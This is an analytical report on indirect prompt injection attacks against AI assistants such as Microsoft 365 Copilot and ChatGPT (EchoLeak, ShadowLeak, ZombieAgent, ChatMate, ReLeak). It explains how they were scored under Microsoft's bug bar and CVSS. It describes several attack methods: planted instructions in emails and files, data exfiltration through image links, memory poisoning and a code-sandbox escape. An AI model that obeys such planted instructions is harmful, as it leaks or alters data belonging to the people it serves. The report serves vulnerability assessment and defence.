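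Head Topics' *RubrikがMicrosoft 365 Copilotの脆弱性と攻撃手法ChatMateを公開* describes a demonstration of about 35 seconds that Lahav showed journalists in Tokyo in November 2026. The attacker typed requests for information such as the text of every document containing passwords and summaries of the victim's personal meetings, and the victim's Copilot answered him. The victim's screen showed only a harmless reply about the document she had uploaded.

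The escape also relied on a conventional software bug in the part of Microsoft's cloud that runs containers, a path traversal, which lets a program reach files outside its permitted folder. Microsoft had designed the sandbox without an internet connection, but the machine underneath it had one. Microsoft could repair the path traversal completely, unlike the prompt injection.

In the third ReLeak attack, Cato's researchers broke the network isolation around Copilot's code interpreter and sent data straight to an outside server, although Microsoft guarantees in its documentation that no traffic can enter or leave these environments. They began reporting the ReLeak flaws in late July, about three months after Microsoft repaired the bug behind ChatMate. Agents that companies build with Microsoft's Agent Builder and Copilot Studio can also use the interpreter, but Antipov says nobody has confirmed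 whether the flaws affected them.

ChatMate and the third ReLeak attack ran code on the vendor's computers, but the harm they demonstrated was still data theft. A flaw in Cursor, a programming tool with a built-in agent, also let an attacker run code through a planted instruction. The Hacker News reports that the flaw could turn harmless commands the developer had approved into a way to run any code the attacker chose. An attacker who can run code on a developer's computer could steal, alter or delete whatever the developer's account can access.

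### What the vendors confirmed

Most of these findings come from companies that sell security products, and several advertise alongside their research. Ravia recommends Aim's protection against attacks like EchoLeak, and Radware invites readers to join a trial of its product for protecting agents. Such companies benefit when a flaw looks alarming, so the responses from Microsoft and OpenAI matter.

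Both companies fixed the flaws on their own servers. Dates for both the report and the fix are available for five of the attacks.

| Attack | Reported to the vendor | Fixed | Approximate time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | January 2025 | May 2025 | 4 months |
| ShadowLeak | 18 June 2025 | Early August 2025 | 7 weeks |
| ZombieAgent | September 2025 | 16 December 2025 | 3 months |
| ChatMate | February 2026 | April 2026 | 2 months |
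| ReLeak (three flaws) | 29 July to 20 August 2026 | 17 September, 11 November and 15 November 2026 | 4 to 16 weeks |

Reddy and Gujral say that Microsoft issued "emergency patches" for EchoLeak, but in their timeline the full fix came about four months after the flaw was reported. The attack may have kept working for much of that time. Microsoft also assigned EchoLeak a CVE and, according to Ravia, confirmed that it had affected no customers. Microsoft paid Rubrik a $48,000 reward for the bug behind ChatMate, which is good evidence that it took the report seriously. OpenAI fixed ShadowLeak without telling Radware and acknowledged the flaw about a month later, on 3 September.

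A fix is good evidence that the attack worked, but it doesn't confirm everything the finder claimed. OpenAI's fix for ShadowLeak, for example, doesn't show whether the attack succeeded every time or would have worked through every connected service. Reddy and Gujral are at a university and have no product to sell, but their study can't answer such questions about EchoLeak because it relies on Aim Labs for the technical details.

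The later attacks also suggest that the fixes were narrow. OpenAI restricted how ChatGPT could use web addresses after ShadowLeak, but Babo still got data out under the new restriction. Microsoft changed Copilot's defences after EchoLeak, but Antipov reports that Copilot could still treat instructions from an untrusted source as part of its task. Copilot's newer abilities, such as creating files, had also given attackers more ways to get data out. In December 2025, the month it fixed ZombieAgent, OpenAI said that some attacks on AI browsers were probably here to stay (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas*).

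### Use against real victims

Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first "real-world" exploit of its kind, meaning that it worked against a product in everyday use. They report that Microsoft found no evidence that anyone had used it against a company, and they credit Aim Labs' private report with preventing harm.

Cato, which found ReLeak, knew of no affected customers or real attacks when it published, according to both Antipov and AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026). This is weaker evidence than Microsoft's statement about EchoLeak, because Cato can't search Microsoft's records. Radware doesn't discuss real victims in either of its two accounts of ShadowLeak.

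A victim might never learn of the attack. Reddy and Gujral say that EchoLeak would have looked like a broken link or picture, and the user saw nothing unusual in ShadowLeak or ChatMate. In ShadowLeak, the user's company also had no network records of the requests. Only OpenAI could have looked for them, so the lack of reported victims doesn't show that there were none.

There are also reasons to think that real use of these attacks was rare. The researchers reported the flaws privately, and the vendors fixed them before the details became public. The fixes were made on the vendors' servers, so they protected every customer at once. Criminals therefore couldn't read about a flaw and attack whoever hadn't installed the update, as they can with software that runs on customers' own computers. To use EchoLeak against Copilot, for example, a criminal would have had to find the flaw himself before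 it was fixed, because the fix was already in place when the details came out in June 2025.

AI agents may be making such flaws easier to find. Cato's researchers directed agents in their work on ReLeak to write test cases, analyse Copilot's refusals and adjust the next tests, and criminals could use agents the same way.

*Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported in August that criminals were developing tools for attacking AI agents with planted instructions. That doesn't show the tools were used successfully, but some attackers had already gone further. Real users could install the malicious OpenClaw skills that Acronis found. These skills are the clearest documented criminal attacks on users of agents in 2026, although the number of skills doesn't show how many people lost data. Unlike EchoLeak, they worked only if the victim installed a skill.

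## Why does an external effect raise the rating of the same injection?

The stranger who emails the office worker can exploit the same weakness to mislead her about a supplier or to steal her contracts. CWE, a public catalogue of software weakness types, covers both attacks in its entry for prompt injection. GCVE's *CWE 1427*, a copy of that entry, describes the consequences as "entirely contextual", because they depend on what the model is connected to. They can be as mild as an offensive reply or as serious as an attacker running code. Anyone rating such a flaw therefore has to consider both the weakness and what an attacker can do with it.

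### Microsoft's scale

Microsoft's security response centre sorts reports about the company's AI products using a published table, the *Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems*, known informally as the AI bug bar. Three of its rows deal with prompt injection.

| What the attacker can do | Severity | In the mailbox example |
|---|---|---|
| Exfiltrate another user's data or perform privileged actions on another user's behalf, with no user interaction | Critical | The assistant processes new mail by itself and sends the contracts to the stranger |
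| The same, with some user interaction, such as one or more clicks | Important | The contracts leave only if she clicks a link in the reply |
| Influence or manipulate the generated output | None given; the entry is "Content-related issue" | The summary describes the supplier as reliable |

"Another user" means anyone except the attacker, so the office worker's own files count. The Critical and Important rows describe the same harm and differ only in what the victim has to do. An attack that only alters the reply gets no severity rating. Microsoft assesses content-related issues separately, under its principles for responsible AI. It does rate some other AI flaws Moderate or Low. For example, it gives a Moderate to an attack that reveals whether a confidential record was in a model's training data. Microsoft also considers how easy a flaw is to exploit, but doesn't specify how much this can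 change a rating.

Before Microsoft had this scale, Marshall, Parikh and colleagues (2019) wrote a supplement to the company's older bug bar to cover attacks against machine learning. The supplement has no entry for prompt injection. The nearest entry is for reprogramming, in which an attacker uses a specially crafted query to make a system do something its creator didn't intend.

When Microsoft introduced the AI scale in August 2023, the criteria were different. Microsoft's *Updating our Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems* called the flaw "command injection" to make clear that getting text into a prompt is not a vulnerability in itself. Making the model perform a completely different task counted, but adding irrelevant information didn't. The severity then depended on who was affected by the altered reply. The flaw was out of scope if only the attacker saw the reply, and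 was rated more severe if other users saw it or if it fed into decisions that affected them. The misleading summary would have met the test for higher severity because the office worker reads it, but it now counts only as a content-related issue.

Microsoft's wording probably changed in the first half of 2025. In late 2024, its bug bounty still excluded injections that produced content only the attacker would see. By July 2025, Microsoft (2025) wrote in *How Microsoft defends against indirect prompt injection attacks* that it considers an injection a vulnerability when it has a security impact, such as data theft or unintended actions. It reasoned that developers include text in a model's input so that the text can influence the output, and that this influence is often harmless.

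In July 2024, Andrew Paverd, a research manager at Microsoft, discussed the scale on The Microsoft Threat Intelligence Podcast's *Hunting for AI Bug Bounty* (2024) and advised bug hunters to look at what an injection allowed them to do. If it could harm other users, they had to report it, but if it only made the AI behave slightly differently, it might not qualify. In May 2026, when the number of reported flaws was rising quickly, Microsoft announced in *A note on this month's Patch Tuesday* (2026) that it was not changing its bug bar for the time being.

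Microsoft's ratings of Copilot flaws don't always match the table. The security research company STAR Labs runs a public tracker that lists three flaws from 2026, each of which let an outsider obtain information. According to STAR Labs' *CVE-2026-26164* (2026), the first required no user interaction, and Microsoft rated it Critical. The flaw in STAR Labs' *CVE-2026-26133* (2026) did require interaction, and Microsoft rated it Important. Both ratings match the table. But STAR Labs' *CVE-2026-24299* (2026) describes a flaw that required interaction and was also harder to exploit, and Microsoft still rated it Critical. Microsoft may have used a different scale for that flaw or made an exception, but the tracker doesn't include an explanation.

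### The argument for the line

Microsoft has not fully explained why it rates external effects above altered replies, but a reader can infer an argument from its scale and examples. Some parts of that argument also apply to altered replies.

An external effect raises the rating mainly because the attacker gains authority he didn't have. The misleading summary adds little to what the stranger could already do, since he could have written his lie about the supplier in the email itself. But the assistant, as a confused deputy, opens company files that he couldn't open himself.

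A Microsoft rule for Windows supports the same conclusion. If an attacker can combine a flaw with something the software does by design to achieve a more serious class of attack, Microsoft rates the flaw at that class. The assistant's email tool works as designed when it sends the contracts, so applying the rule to the assistant would mean rating the injection as data theft, even though the injection alone only changes what the model writes.

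An altered reply can give the attacker some credibility, but not authority. The security company Permiso found that text added to an email could make Copilot display convincing security alerts in its summary. An employee might distrust such an alert in a stranger's email but believe it when it comes from Copilot. The attacker still can't open any file he couldn't open before, so he has to persuade the employee to do something for him.

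The harm also falls on someone other than the person who wrote the instruction. This was the main test in the 2023 scale, and it is a good reason to rate an indirect injection above a prank in which someone makes a chatbot insult them. But it doesn't justify rating theft above deception, because the office worker is the victim of both the theft and the misleading summary.

Another difference is whether a person has a chance to prevent the harm. The false claim about the supplier causes no harm until someone believes it and acts on it. Before acting, the office worker may ask a colleague or open the original email and see that something is wrong. When the assistant sends the contracts, she has no chance to check first.

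Some agents act without any human involvement. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Copilot Studio Agent Vulnerability to Prompt Injection* (2025) describes a test in which the security company Zenity built a replica of an agent that the consultancy McKinsey had created with Microsoft's tools. Zenity sent the replica an email containing a planted instruction, and it emailed customer data back. The article's author generally distrusts security researchers' reports because so many are exaggerated, but called this one sobering.

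However, a person's involvement doesn't always protect against an attack. Someone who clicks a link to see the rest of a summary has not knowingly agreed to send their contracts to a stranger. Microsoft's Important rating covers both this kind of click and one that follows a clear warning, although only the warning gives the user a real chance to stop the attack. An attack that only changes text may also involve no person, if another program reads the text and acts on it.

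Disclosure is especially worrying because it can't be undone. The company might restore a deleted file from a backup or remove a false calendar event, but it can't take back a contract that the stranger has read. An altered reply is easy to correct until someone relies on it, as when the office worker pays a false invoice. Reversibility is therefore a reason to rate disclosure above many other external effects, but not a reason to rate every external effect above every altered reply. Microsoft's AI scale has no entry for reversibility.

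Finally, one action can reach other systems. Microsoft gives the example of an assistant that sends the user's colleagues phishing links, which trick people into revealing passwords or other secrets. The messages pass the usual checks for forged senders because they come from the user's real account. An assistant that runs commands might run them with all of the user's permissions. A reply on a screen normally doesn't reach other systems unless the user forwards it or another agent reads it.

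The gain in authority is the only part of this argument that never applies to an attack that produces nothing but text. It is also the part that Microsoft's phrase "privileged actions on behalf of another user" describes best. But the phrase is hard to apply to some attacks, because Microsoft doesn't define a privileged action.

### Replies with pictures and links

An agent's reply can cause an external effect even if the agent makes no tool call to send the data. Reddy and Gujral explain that in EchoLeak, the data left when the victim's browser automatically fetched an image in Copilot's answer. On Microsoft's scale this is Critical, provided that asking Copilot an ordinary question doesn't count as user interaction. If the attacker instead puts the data in a link's URL, the victim has to click the link, so the same theft is only Important. Rating attacks by whether the agent used a tool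 would misrate both.

An injection's rating can depend as much on how the planted text gets in as on how the data gets out. Johann Rehberger, a security researcher who has reported many such flaws, found that Microsoft's Azure AI Playground, a site for trying out models, could leak a conversation through a picture. In *Microsoft Fixes Data Exfiltration Vulnerability in Azure AI Playground*, a post on his blog Embrace The Red, he rated the flaw only Medium because the site had no connection that could bring outside content into the conversation. The victim would presumably have had to paste in the attacker's text. Microsoft's scale has no middle rating for prompt injection, so the nearest row would be Important, unless Microsoft lowered the rating because the attack was difficult.

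A summary that contains a phishing link is harder to rate. The attacker has only influenced the output, which would make it a content-related issue. But if the office worker clicks the link and types in her password, the attacker has obtained her data after one or more clicks, which seems to fit the Important row. Microsoft doesn't specify whether data counts as exfiltrated when a deceived user hands it over.

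CVE-2026-26133, the Copilot flaw that Microsoft rated Important, may be an example of an external effect raising a rating. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-24950* (2026) describes it as a way for hidden instructions in files or email to manipulate summaries and lead users into harmful actions. Microsoft calls the flaw information disclosure in its title, so Microsoft may have been rating a direct loss of data rather than the phishing-like deception. The rating doesn't establish that every phishing link in a summary would be Important, and a false alert asking the user to call a phone number might well get no severity rating.

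### Unsent drafts and read-only searches

Suppose the planted instruction makes the assistant write a reply to the stranger, paste the contracts into it and leave it in the drafts folder. As a defence, Microsoft lets Copilot in Outlook write a message but requires the user to approve and send it. If the office worker sends the draft without reading it, the contracts leave after some user interaction, so the flaw would be rated Important. If she notices the contracts and deletes the draft, nobody obtains them.

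The rating has to cover the flaw in general, before anyone knows what a particular user will do. Microsoft's table doesn't specify how likely the user's mistake must be. She could easily send a draft she asked for without noticing an extra recipient, but she is less likely to accidentally send one addressed to an unknown person with forty pages of contracts in it. Rating the first as Important and the second lower would be reasonable, but the table has no lower severity for an injection. It also doesn't specify whether saving the draft is already a privileged action, since the assistant has changed her mailbox.

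A search that only reads files raises a similar problem. The stranger's instruction might make the assistant search for contracts and then stop. The assistant has used permissions that the stranger lacks, so on a literal reading it has performed a privileged action for another user, which would be Critical if the assistant's own user didn't have to do anything. Microsoft can't intend that, because the assistant's user is allowed to see the contracts and the stranger has learned nothing. A more sensible rating would depend on whether the assistant can pass the results on.

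Even then, raters can't rely on the label "read-only", because a request for a web page can carry data out. Microsoft also warns about covert channels, in which the attacker learns something from whether a tool call happens. For example, an attacker who can see whether the assistant calls a tool could instruct it to make the call only if a certain contract exists. He would then learn whether the contract exists, which is one bit of data. The Critical row sets no minimum amount of data, so Microsoft would have to decide whether one bit was enough for a Critical rating.

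### Changes to memory and files

An assistant's memory lasts beyond the conversation, so changing it is an external effect even if the only result is different text later. Microsoft found companies doing this for advertising by hiding instructions in "Summarize with AI" buttons on web pages. When a visitor clicked the button, the instructions told their assistant to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it first. Microsoft counted more than 50 different prompts from 31 companies in 14 industries. It warned that the resulting bias could affect advice about health, finance and security without the user knowing.

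Microsoft's scale supports two ratings for the advertising case. The attacker has influenced the assistant's output, which is a content-related issue. The attacker has also changed another user's stored data, after a click, which would be rated Important if writing to memory is a privileged action. The choice is easier when the stored instruction tells the assistant to leak data, as in Radware's ZombieAgent demonstration, because the data theft can be rated directly. The advertising case involves no data theft, and its harm depends on what the user asks about in later months.

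The AI scale covers changes to a user's own files more clearly. If the stranger gets the assistant to delete the office worker's contracts, the assistant has used her permissions for his purposes. The flaw is Critical if the attack requires no action from her and Important if she has to click. But deleting one obsolete note would get the same rating as deleting every contract, because the rating doesn't depend on the amount of damage.

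Microsoft uses its severity scale for online services to rate web flaws such as cross-site request forgery, in which a hostile web page makes the victim's browser send a request to another site where the victim is logged in. Like the mailbox attack, this misuses someone else's valid login. In Microsoft's examples, the rating depends on the damage: resetting any user's credentials is Critical, changing a user's email address and then taking over the account is Important, and adding a personal note to the account is Moderate.

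These examples would help with several of the cases above. Saving an unwanted draft or an advertiser's note in the assistant's memory resembles the personal note, so Moderate seems about right for both if nothing worse follows. Deleting customer records would rate higher, because Microsoft puts customer data in its most sensitive class, for data whose destruction would seriously harm the business. Microsoft's *Exciting updates to the Copilot (AI) Bounty Program* says the company began using the online-services scale alongside the AI scale for its consumer Copilot products, so there is precedent for applying it to AI. But Microsoft has not published a version of these examples for AI agents or explained which scale takes priority when the two give different ratings.

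### Can an altered reply be worse than a leak?

The main objection to rating external effects higher is that words alone can do serious harm. Suppose the stranger's instruction makes the assistant give his bank account number when the office worker asks where to pay a supplier, and she transfers a large sum to him. The assistant has used no tool except to read her mail, and she made the payment herself. Under Microsoft's scale, the altered answer looks like a content-related issue, while an attack that automatically leaked the office lunch rota could be Critical, even though the leak would do her company much less harm.

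She might also have no way to notice the change. Microsoft warns that subtle differences in phrasing can manipulate an AI system while leaving little or no obvious trace, according to Help Net Security's *Microsoft details AI prompt abuse techniques targeting AI assistants*. A person is most likely to catch the error when the reply is absurd, and a competent attacker would make it plausible.

Programs can also act on text, so a model that produces only text can still cause an action. OWASP's *LLM05:2025 Improper Output Handling* gives the example of a chatbot whose reply is passed without proper checks to an extension with administrative functions, causing the extension to shut down for maintenance. MITRE, which maintains the CWE catalogue, notes that in systems with several agents, unchecked AI output may trigger another agent, with effects that depend on what that agent can access.

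Defenders of the line reply that a severity scale rates security impact and that harmful content needs a different assessment. A security team can test whether data left a mailbox or a file changed, but it can't easily test how many readers would believe a false sentence. Models also make false statements when nobody is attacking them, and issuing a security rating for each one would take up most of a team's time. Microsoft does accept reports of harmful content. Its *Copilot Bounty Program* directs researchers to mark them as "AI derived harm", although these reports don't normally earn a bounty.

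Other companies make similar distinctions. Google (2023) sends complaints about copyrighted material in AI output to a separate reporting channel. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025), a study of AI vendors' disclosure policies, quotes Amazon's explanation that some reports may be only "about responsible AI usage", with no clear security impact for the vendor to verify. Eight vendors in the study excluded reports that didn't demonstrate enough impact.

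This argument is convincing for offensive jokes and ordinary mistakes. It is weaker for the false bank account number, because an attacker chose that error to make a particular person do a particular thing. The office worker relied on the answer being accurate, so she suffered something very close to a loss of integrity, even though the original email and the company's records are unchanged. Assessing such cases separately would be reasonable if that assessment also produced a severity. In Microsoft's table it doesn't, so customers can't easily compare a deceptive reply with a data leak when deciding which to deal with first.

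The reply doesn't work at all when software acts on the text automatically. In David C's example, a CV contains a hidden instruction. If a recruiter reads the model's recommendation and decides for herself, the attack has changed only the advice she receives. If the software books an interview as soon as the model recommends the candidate, he has caused an action he had no authority to take, and the attack should be rated on that basis. The 2023 version of Microsoft's scale gave a higher severity in both situations, because the manipulated response was used in a decision that affected someone else.

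## How does CVSS, the standard scoring system, score these attacks?

CVSS can score both a misleading summary and a stolen contract on the same scale from 0 to 10, which Microsoft's table can't do. The rater chooses a value for each of several properties, and a fixed method turns those values into a score. But FIRST wrote the properties for ordinary software, and careful raters can choose different values for an AI assistant. In the EchoLeak attack, one email made Microsoft 365 Copilot leak company data through a picture's web address. Microsoft scored the attack at 9.3, while the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) scored it at 7.5.

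### The eight base properties

Both scores use CVSS 3.1, which has eight base properties. Four describe how easily an attacker can exploit the flaw, and three describe the losses. The eighth, Scope, indicates whether the harm extends beyond the security authority of the vulnerable component. FIRST assigns a number to each value of the other seven properties for use in the formula, and the value of Scope determines which version of the formula applies.

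| Property | What the rater has to decide | Values and their numbers | Microsoft's choice for EchoLeak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack Vector (AV) | How close the attacker has to be | Network 0.85, Adjacent 0.62, Local 0.55, Physical 0.2 | Network |
| Attack Complexity (AC) | Whether success depends on conditions outside his control | Low 0.77, High 0.44 | Low |
| Privileges Required (PR) | What access he needs beforehand | None 0.85, Low 0.62, High 0.27 (0.68 and 0.5 for Low and High if Scope is Changed) | None |
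| User Interaction (UI) | Whether another person has to take part | None 0.85, Required 0.62 | None |
| Scope (S) | Whether the harm reaches another security authority | Unchanged, Changed | Changed |
| Confidentiality (C) | How much secret information the attacker obtains | High 0.56, Low 0.22, None 0 | High |
| Integrity (I) | How much information he can alter | High 0.56, Low 0.22, None 0 | Low |
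| Availability (A) | How far he can put the component out of service | High 0.56, Low 0.22, None 0 | None |

Anyone on the internet can send a Copilot user an email, so the Attack Vector is Network. Attack Complexity is Low if the attacker can expect repeated success, which is hard to judge when the model doesn't always follow the injected instruction. Privileges Required covers only the access the attacker has before the attack. The sender of the EchoLeak email needed no account, so the value is None, and it would still be None if Copilot could open every file in the company. What an agent can access or do therefore affects the score only through Scope and the impacts on confidentiality, integrity and availability.

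The User Interaction metric is less clear. FIRST defines it by whether a separate user, or a process that a user started, has to participate "in some manner". In EchoLeak, the employee had to ask Copilot a question before it would retrieve the email, which counts as participation if the definition is read literally. Microsoft and NVD both chose None, which makes sense if ordinary use of a product doesn't count, but the specification doesn't make that exception.

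Both raters scored EchoLeak's confidentiality loss as High. A loss is High if the attacker obtains everything in the component, or obtains only some of it but the disclosure causes direct, serious harm. It is Low if the amount or kind of information lost is limited, or if the attacker can't control what he gets. The EchoLeak attacker had only partial control, because he didn't know what the employee would ask. But he could tell the model to pick out the most sensitive information available, and FIRST says base scores should assume the reasonable worst case.

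The rater counts only what the attacker gains, and only outcomes that the attacker can confidently achieve. If the mailbox assistant searches for contracts and then stops, the attacker gains nothing, so there is no confidentiality loss. If the attacker learns from the search that a certain contract exists, the loss is Low.

### EchoLeak's two published scores

CVSS records a rater's choices in a short string called a vector. Both vectors for EchoLeak begin with `AV:N/AC:L/PR:N/UI:N`. Microsoft's ends with `S:C/C:H/I:L/A:N`, which gives 9.3, or Critical. NVD's ends with `S:U/C:H/I:N/A:N`, which gives 7.5, or High. GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), a copy of the flaw's public record, still listed both scores in mid-November 2026, with NVD's as primary and Microsoft's as secondary. Other databases show only one score. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute,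 gives Microsoft's 9.3.

Microsoft and NVD agree on six properties of EchoLeak and differ on Scope and Integrity. The EchoLeak record contains no explanation from either of them. Some disagreement between them is normal. NVD's *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for Microsoft Corporation as of 10/24/2025* (2025) reports 83.4 percent alignment between Microsoft's values and NVD's own.

NVD scored no integrity loss, which matches the published attack, since it copied data out and changed none of the company's records. Microsoft may have counted the altered reply as an integrity loss, because the attacker got Copilot to include a picture that neither Microsoft nor the employee wanted. That reading fits awkwardly with FIRST's rule that, when Scope is Changed, the losses should describe either the vulnerable component or the impacted component, "whichever suffers the most severe outcome". If the impacted component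 is the company's store of mail and files, it lost confidentiality but not integrity. Microsoft's vector is easier to justify if a rater may choose the worse component separately for each kind of loss, which the wording doesn't clearly rule out.

Microsoft also added three optional values that describe the flaw's state at the time: no working exploit code was available, an official fix existed, and the vendor had confirmed the flaw. FIRST's formula multiplies the base score by 0.91 for the first value and 0.95 for the second, and the third leaves it unchanged. The adjusted score works out to 8.1. Microsoft's own vector therefore supports both a Critical base score of 9.3 and a High adjusted score, though the databases put the base score first.

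### How the formula produces 9.3

The following calculation uses Microsoft's base values and the numbers in the table above.

1. Combine the three losses: 1 − (1 − 0.56) × (1 − 0.22) × (1 − 0) = 0.6568.
2. Turn the result into an impact figure. With Scope Changed, this is 7.52 × (0.6568 − 0.029) − 3.25 × (0.6568 − 0.02)<sup>15</sup> = 4.717.
3. Multiply the four values for ease of attack by 8.22: 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.887.
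4. Add the two figures and, because Scope is Changed, multiply by 1.08: 1.08 × (4.717 + 3.887) = 9.293. Any result above 10 becomes 10. CVSS always rounds up to one decimal place, so the score is 9.3.

The public record lists the second and third results as 4.7 and 3.9. NVD's *CVSS v3.1 Equations* gives the same method. With Scope Unchanged, the impact figure is 6.42 times the combined loss, and the rater doesn't multiply by 1.08 at the end.

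The first step combines the losses by having each one take a share of what the others have left. A second loss therefore adds less than it would alone, and the combined figure is always below 1. If the impact figure is zero or less, the whole score is zero, however easy the attack is.

FIRST's working group sorted real vulnerabilities into severity levels by judgement, then worked with the accounting firm Deloitte & Touche to adjust the formula until its scores roughly matched. Numbers in the formula such as 7.52 and 3.25 come from this fitting, not from measurement. The group accepted errors of up to half a point. FIRST says that a combination of metric values the experts meant to be High may score anywhere from 6.6 to 9.3, so EchoLeak's score of 9.3 doesn't prove that they would have called it Critical.

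### Changing one property at a time

The table below shows how much the score changes when one or two of the chosen values are different. Microsoft and NVD published the scores in the first and fifth rows. The others are calculated with FIRST's formula.

| Version of EchoLeak | Scope and losses | User interaction | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's vector | S:C/C:H/I:L/A:N | None | 9.3, Critical |
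| Microsoft's vector with Scope Unchanged | S:U/C:H/I:L/A:N | None | 8.2, High |
| Microsoft's vector with interaction Required | S:C/C:H/I:L/A:N | Required | 8.2, High |
| Microsoft's vector with no integrity loss | S:C/C:H/I:N/A:N | None | 8.6, High |
| NVD's vector | S:U/C:H/I:N/A:N | None | 7.5, High |
| NVD's vector with interaction Required | S:U/C:H/I:N/A:N | Required | 6.5, Medium |
| An injection that only alters the reply | S:U/C:N/I:L/A:N | None | 5.3, Medium |

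Scope accounts for 1.1 of the 1.8 points between Microsoft's score and NVD's, and Integrity accounts for the other 0.7. Any one of the three changes to Microsoft's vector lowers EchoLeak's score below the Critical range. The version with Scope Unchanged (about 8.10 before rounding) and the version with interaction Required (about 8.16) both score 8.2 because CVSS rounds up to one decimal place.

A rater who accepted NVD's view of Scope and Integrity, but also counted the employee's question as user interaction, would score the attack 6.5. The same attack could therefore be Medium, High or Critical, and the specification gives some support for every choice. All of these scores are still higher than that of the injection that only alters a reply, as they would be on Microsoft's scale.

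The formula also can't distinguish a click from an ordinary question. CVSS 3.1 lowers the score when an attack requires user interaction, as Microsoft's severity table does. But an attack that needs an employee to ask about leave and one that needs an employee to click through a security warning would both be rated Required, if asking a question counts as interaction at all.

### Is Copilot separate from the mail it reads?

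FIRST defines a security authority as a mechanism, such as an application, an operating system or a sandbox, that controls which people or programs may use which resources. Scope is Changed when a vulnerability in a component under one authority harms a component under another. For an assistant, the rater has to decide whether the developer's software and the user's mail and files are under the same authority.

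On one reading, Microsoft 365 is a single authority. Copilot searches only what the employee may see, under the same permissions that apply when she opens a file herself. EchoLeak misused access that Copilot already had rather than defeating those permissions, and the data it leaked belonged to the same Microsoft service. On this reading, Scope is Unchanged, which is NVD's value.

On the other reading, the fault is in Copilot, but the harm is to mail and file systems that enforce their own permissions. FIRST allows a rater to treat two components with separate authorities as one if one serves only the other, such as a database used by a single application. A company's mailboxes don't serve only Copilot, because employees also use them through ordinary mail programs. This reading supports Microsoft's value, Changed.

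Scope depends on which component suffers the loss, not on where the attacker is. Company data reaching an outsider is therefore not enough to justify choosing Changed, even though FIRST informally describes a change of Scope as breaching a trust boundary. Data reaches an outsider in almost every remote theft, including one in which an attacker reads a web application's own database.

The specification seems to support Changed slightly better if the rater treats Copilot and the mail service as separate components, because the exception for a supporting database doesn't fit. NVD's reading is still reasonable if the rater treats the permission system shared across Microsoft 365 as the authority. FIRST gives an application and an operating system as examples of authorities, but doesn't explain how to treat a suite of cloud services under one set of permissions.

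Scope is easier to decide when the services belong to different companies. In Radware's ShadowLeak attack, an OpenAI agent read a Gmail account and leaked what it found. OpenAI controls what the agent can do and Google controls access to the mailbox, so Changed fits well. If the only impact is a High confidentiality loss and the remaining values match EchoLeak's, the calculated score is 8.6. The same theft by an assistant under the mail provider's own authority would score 7.5. The victim loses the same messages in both cases, so the 1.1-point difference comes only from whether the agent and the mailbox are under the same authority.

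Scope is also clearer for part of Rubrik's ChatMate attack. Copilot ran code in a sandbox, and the planted instructions helped the attacker reach the machine outside it. FIRST names a sandbox as an example of a security authority, so escaping one to affect that machine changes the Scope. The rater doesn't need to decide whether Copilot is separate from the employee's mail.

### Altered replies, deletions and small leaks

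The mailbox assistant example shows how CVSS handles differences that Microsoft's AI scale leaves out. The scores below are calculated for attacks that come over the network, have low complexity, and require no prior access or user interaction.

| What the stranger achieves | Losses | Scope Unchanged | Scope Changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant gives a misleading summary | I:L | 5.3 | Does not apply |
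| The assistant leaks the office lunch rota | C:L | 5.3 | 5.8 |
| The assistant deletes one obsolete note | I:L | 5.3 | 5.8 |
| The assistant sends out all the contracts | C:H | 7.5 | 8.6 |
| The assistant deletes all the contracts | I:H | 7.5 | 8.6 |
| The assistant sends out and then deletes all the contracts | C:H/I:H | 9.1 | 10.0 |

Unlike Microsoft's AI scale, CVSS scores the leaked contracts higher than the leaked rota, by at least two points. It also scores the deletion of every contract higher than the deletion of an old note. The lower scores assume a flaw that allows only the smaller loss. If the flaw would let the stranger take any file, the rater should score the loss of the contracts, because the base score covers the reasonable worst case.

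CVSS counts deleting a file as a loss of Integrity, because FIRST reserves Availability for the loss of the component itself, and the file service keeps working after the contracts are deleted. Confidentiality and Integrity have the same weights in the formula, so sending out all the contracts scores the same as deleting them. The base score doesn't reflect that a company can often reverse a deletion but not a disclosure.

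The misleading summary scores 5.3 only if the rater counts it as a Low loss of integrity. This is reasonable because FIRST defines integrity as the "trustworthiness and veracity of information". But FIRST's description of a Low loss also refers to modifying data, and the stranger hasn't modified any stored data. A rater who required such a change would record no losses and give a score of 0.0, which would resemble how Microsoft treats altered replies.

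A rater could also argue for a score above 5.3 when the attacker chooses the falsehood carefully, as with the false bank account number for a supplier. A partial change counts as a High integrity loss if it has a direct, serious consequence, which would raise the score to 7.5. But FIRST defines that consequence as one to the impacted component, and the attack does little harm to the assistant itself. FIRST also excludes monetary losses from CVSS. Under a literal reading, the false payment details therefore still score 5.3, the same as leaking a lunch rota with Scope Unchanged.

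That tie is better than having no rating for the altered reply, because a customer can compare the two flaws. But the CVSS score doesn't reflect how much harm the words could cause, so the company has to consider the likely size of the fraud separately when it decides which flaw to repair first.

### What CVSS 4.0 changes

FIRST released CVSS 4.0 in November 2023. *Common Vulnerability Scoring System Version 4.0* lists Scope as "retired". The rater now records losses of confidentiality, integrity and availability twice, once for the vulnerable system and once for any subsequent systems, which are the systems harmed through it. In a vector, VC, VI and VA are the losses in the vulnerable system, and SC, SI and SA are the losses in subsequent systems.

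This removes the awkward choice in Microsoft's EchoLeak vector. A rater who thinks that Copilot lost some integrity and the company's files lost confidentiality can record each loss where it happened. In version 3.1, a Changed value means that another component was involved but doesn't show which losses belong to it.

User Interaction now has three values. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0* (2023) defines them by how much the user has to do:

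- None means that nobody except the attacker has to take part.
- Passive means limited, involuntary interaction, such as visiting a web page that an attacker has altered.
- Active means a specific and conscious act, such as importing a file in a particular way or accepting a security warning.

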